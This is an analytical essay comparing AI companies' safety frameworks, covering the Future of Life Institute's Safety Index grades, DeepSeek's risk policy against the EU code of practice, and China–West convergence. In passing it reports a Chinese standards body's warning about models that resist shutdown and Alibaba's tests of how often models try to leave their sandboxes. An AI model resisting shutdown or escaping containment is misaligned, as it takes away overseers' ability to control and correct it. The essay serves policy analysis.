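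OpenAI published an essay the same day in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before a system crosses each threshold. They also called for common industry standards, so that companies that test for longer do not lose out to faster ones. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position. The essay is a proposal for society and adds no rule to the Preparedness Framework, so it is much weaker evidence of OpenAI's conduct than the pause.

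Amodei also wants to make such measures American law, according to UA.News. Companies would have to assess a model before each new training run and before internal use, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. A regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. He argues that only a law can make every company comply, which is hard to dispute after a year in which the four developers loosened their own promises.

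### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies directly, although its grades cover much more than written frameworks. The institute published editions in December 2025 and July 2026.

For the July edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. It also sent the companies a survey, which Zhipu answered and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Seven outside experts, including the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi, then graded the companies against fixed standards. Each expert graded only some of the areas and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores. A score of 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

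| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
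| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

In December, Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades, The Independent reported. The July scores make it harder to describe the gap as one between China and the West. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, close to the 0.77 average for Meta, xAI and Mistral, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind averaged 2.32. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) had already described a divide between those three and the other companies, and attributed it to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety work and uneven testing.

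The December reviewers praised China's binding rules on labels and incident reports, which gave Chinese companies some credit, and the institute briefed the reviewers on Chinese law again for the July edition. But in July it also said that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation, not leadership by the companies. It called leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". The distinction between regulation and leadership is fair, because obeying a labelling law is little evidence that a company would hold back a model that helps with pathogens.

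### Does the index reward paperwork?

A Chinese developer could object that the index measures how well a company publishes documents in the Western style. The grades give this objection some support, because Zhipu and Alibaba trail OpenAI by much less where reviewers can look at model behaviour directly. In risk assessment, which relies heavily on published tests, Zhipu and Alibaba got an F and OpenAI got a C+. In current harms, where the institute uses the models' benchmark results, Zhipu and Alibaba got a C- and OpenAI got a C.

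Some indicators also suit certain companies better than others. One is participation in a reporting scheme run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Another is protection against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards. A developer can enforce this on its own servers, but can hardly do so once it has published the weights. A third is support for a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute organised that statement itself, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute.

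Open-weight developers outside China have a similar complaint. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the French company Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models. Since Mistral is not Chinese, its low grade suggests that openness and limited disclosure explain part of the Chinese companies' results.

The main reply is that people outside a company have to decide whether to trust a model, and they cannot base that decision on tests they have never seen. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies feel pressure to improve. It also admits that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work, so a low grade does not prove that a company has done little safety work.

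Publishing a framework would not be enough to earn a good grade, because safety frameworks are only one of six equally weighted areas. If DeepSeek's new policy had earned the same C- for safety frameworks as Meta's, the company's overall score would have risen from 0.47 to at most 0.75. A framework rated as highly as Anthropic's would have raised it to at most 0.92. Both scores are a D-. To do better, DeepSeek would also have to publish test results, improve how its models behave and strengthen its governance, all of which take more than writing a policy.

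The benchmarks behind the current harms grade test things such as toxicity, honesty and refusals, so a C- there does not show that a model is safe against a determined attacker or will let people shut it down.

### DeepSeek's four risks and the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test such models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including companies based elsewhere and those that release their models' weights openly. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

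The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show compliance in another way. The code's four specified risks are very close to DeepSeek's:

| EU code of practice | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Chemical and biological risks |
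| Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |

DeepSeek's scope differs only in leaving out radiological and nuclear risks. Its wording is also close to the EU's. IT Home quotes DeepSeek on systemic risks arising from its models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities", and the AI Act likewise defines systemic risk by a model's "high-impact capabilities". DeepSeek uses the term for all four of its dangers together, as the EU does, while the Shanghai framework treats systemic risk as a separate category alongside misuse and loss of control.

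DeepSeek therefore probably borrowed from the EU text, either directly or through other people's work. It may have done so through Concordia AI's work, since Concordia used "systemic risk" in the same broad sense in the title of its November assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

It is harder to say whether DeepSeek wrote the policy because of EU duties. The timing fits, because the European Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to start in August 2026, four months before the policy appeared. The policy is also a public summary of a longer framework, and signatories to the code are asked to publish such a summary where this would help to reduce risk. But the duties apply in full only if a DeepSeek model counts as having systemic risk. Actualno attributes the policy to changes in China, where agents had become more capable and TC260 had just warned about models that resist shutdown.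 IT Home and Exame don't mention the EU in their accounts of the policy. The EU may have been one reason among several, but it would be a mistake to describe the policy as EU compliance unless DeepSeek says so.

In August 2025, the European Commission published its first list of signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but no leading Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. If DeepSeek signed, it would have to send its full framework to the EU's AI Office, which would be a stronger commitment than publishing a summary.

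California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so OpenAI and Anthropic deserve less credit than before for simply having one. DeepSeek's publication, by contrast, went beyond any published Chinese requirement.

### How far the two sides have converged

Singer hoped in January 2025 that shared promises could lead to a global industry consensus on safety. At that time the two sides were similar mostly in vocabulary. By December 2026 DeepSeek had also adopted the basic Western procedure of naming severe risks, setting levels and linking them to release. Western developers had meanwhile made their promises depend more on competitors, which brought them somewhat closer to DeepSeek's approach.

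With only one leading Chinese developer involved, though, it would be premature to speak of a Chinese approach to safety frameworks.

The difference over open weights will probably last, because it comes from how the companies do business. Inc. Russia points out that open models were one of DeepSeek's main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic, and that customers who need to keep confidential data on their own computers could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot if DeepSeek closed its best models. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026), observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force its developers to close their models, but open releases have continued. A Chinese framework that allows open release therefore needs stricter conditions than an American one that can rely on filters and account bans. DeepSeek sets such conditions for models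 at L2 and L3, but not for those at L1.

Americans often see the state's role as the deepest difference between Chinese and Western frameworks. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats AI systems as instruments of political control and great-power competition. If so, a Chinese company might have to ignore its own framework when the Party wanted a model released or kept secret. This is a real risk that no company document could remove.

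But the American government intervened more visibly in releases in 2026. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber abilities. The companies' own frameworks did not trigger these restrictions. In both countries, then, readers cannot predict from a company's framework alone whether a model will be released. The American interventions became public within weeks, though, while a private instruction from Beijing might not.

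**Disclosure.** In its 2025 report on DeepSeek's private tests, the South China Morning Post wrote that American companies publish their findings while Chinese companies do not. DeepSeek has now promised to publish summaries of its results, which could quickly narrow this difference. It is the easiest of the three to remove, because a company can publish its test results without changing its business model or asking for a new law.

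Outside testing in China and the West may also become more alike. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body to set practical benchmarks for their own safety commitments, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). CAICT does similar work for the Chinese pledge, but the American body would be independent of the government. Both arrangements risk having tests set by people who want the industry to pass.

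Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the two companies were also discussing a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Neither plan was final in September. Chinese developers can examine one another's open-weight models without such an agreement, because they can download them. They could publish thorough tests of their rivals' models now, and Alibaba made a start by comparing how often models try to leave their sandboxes.
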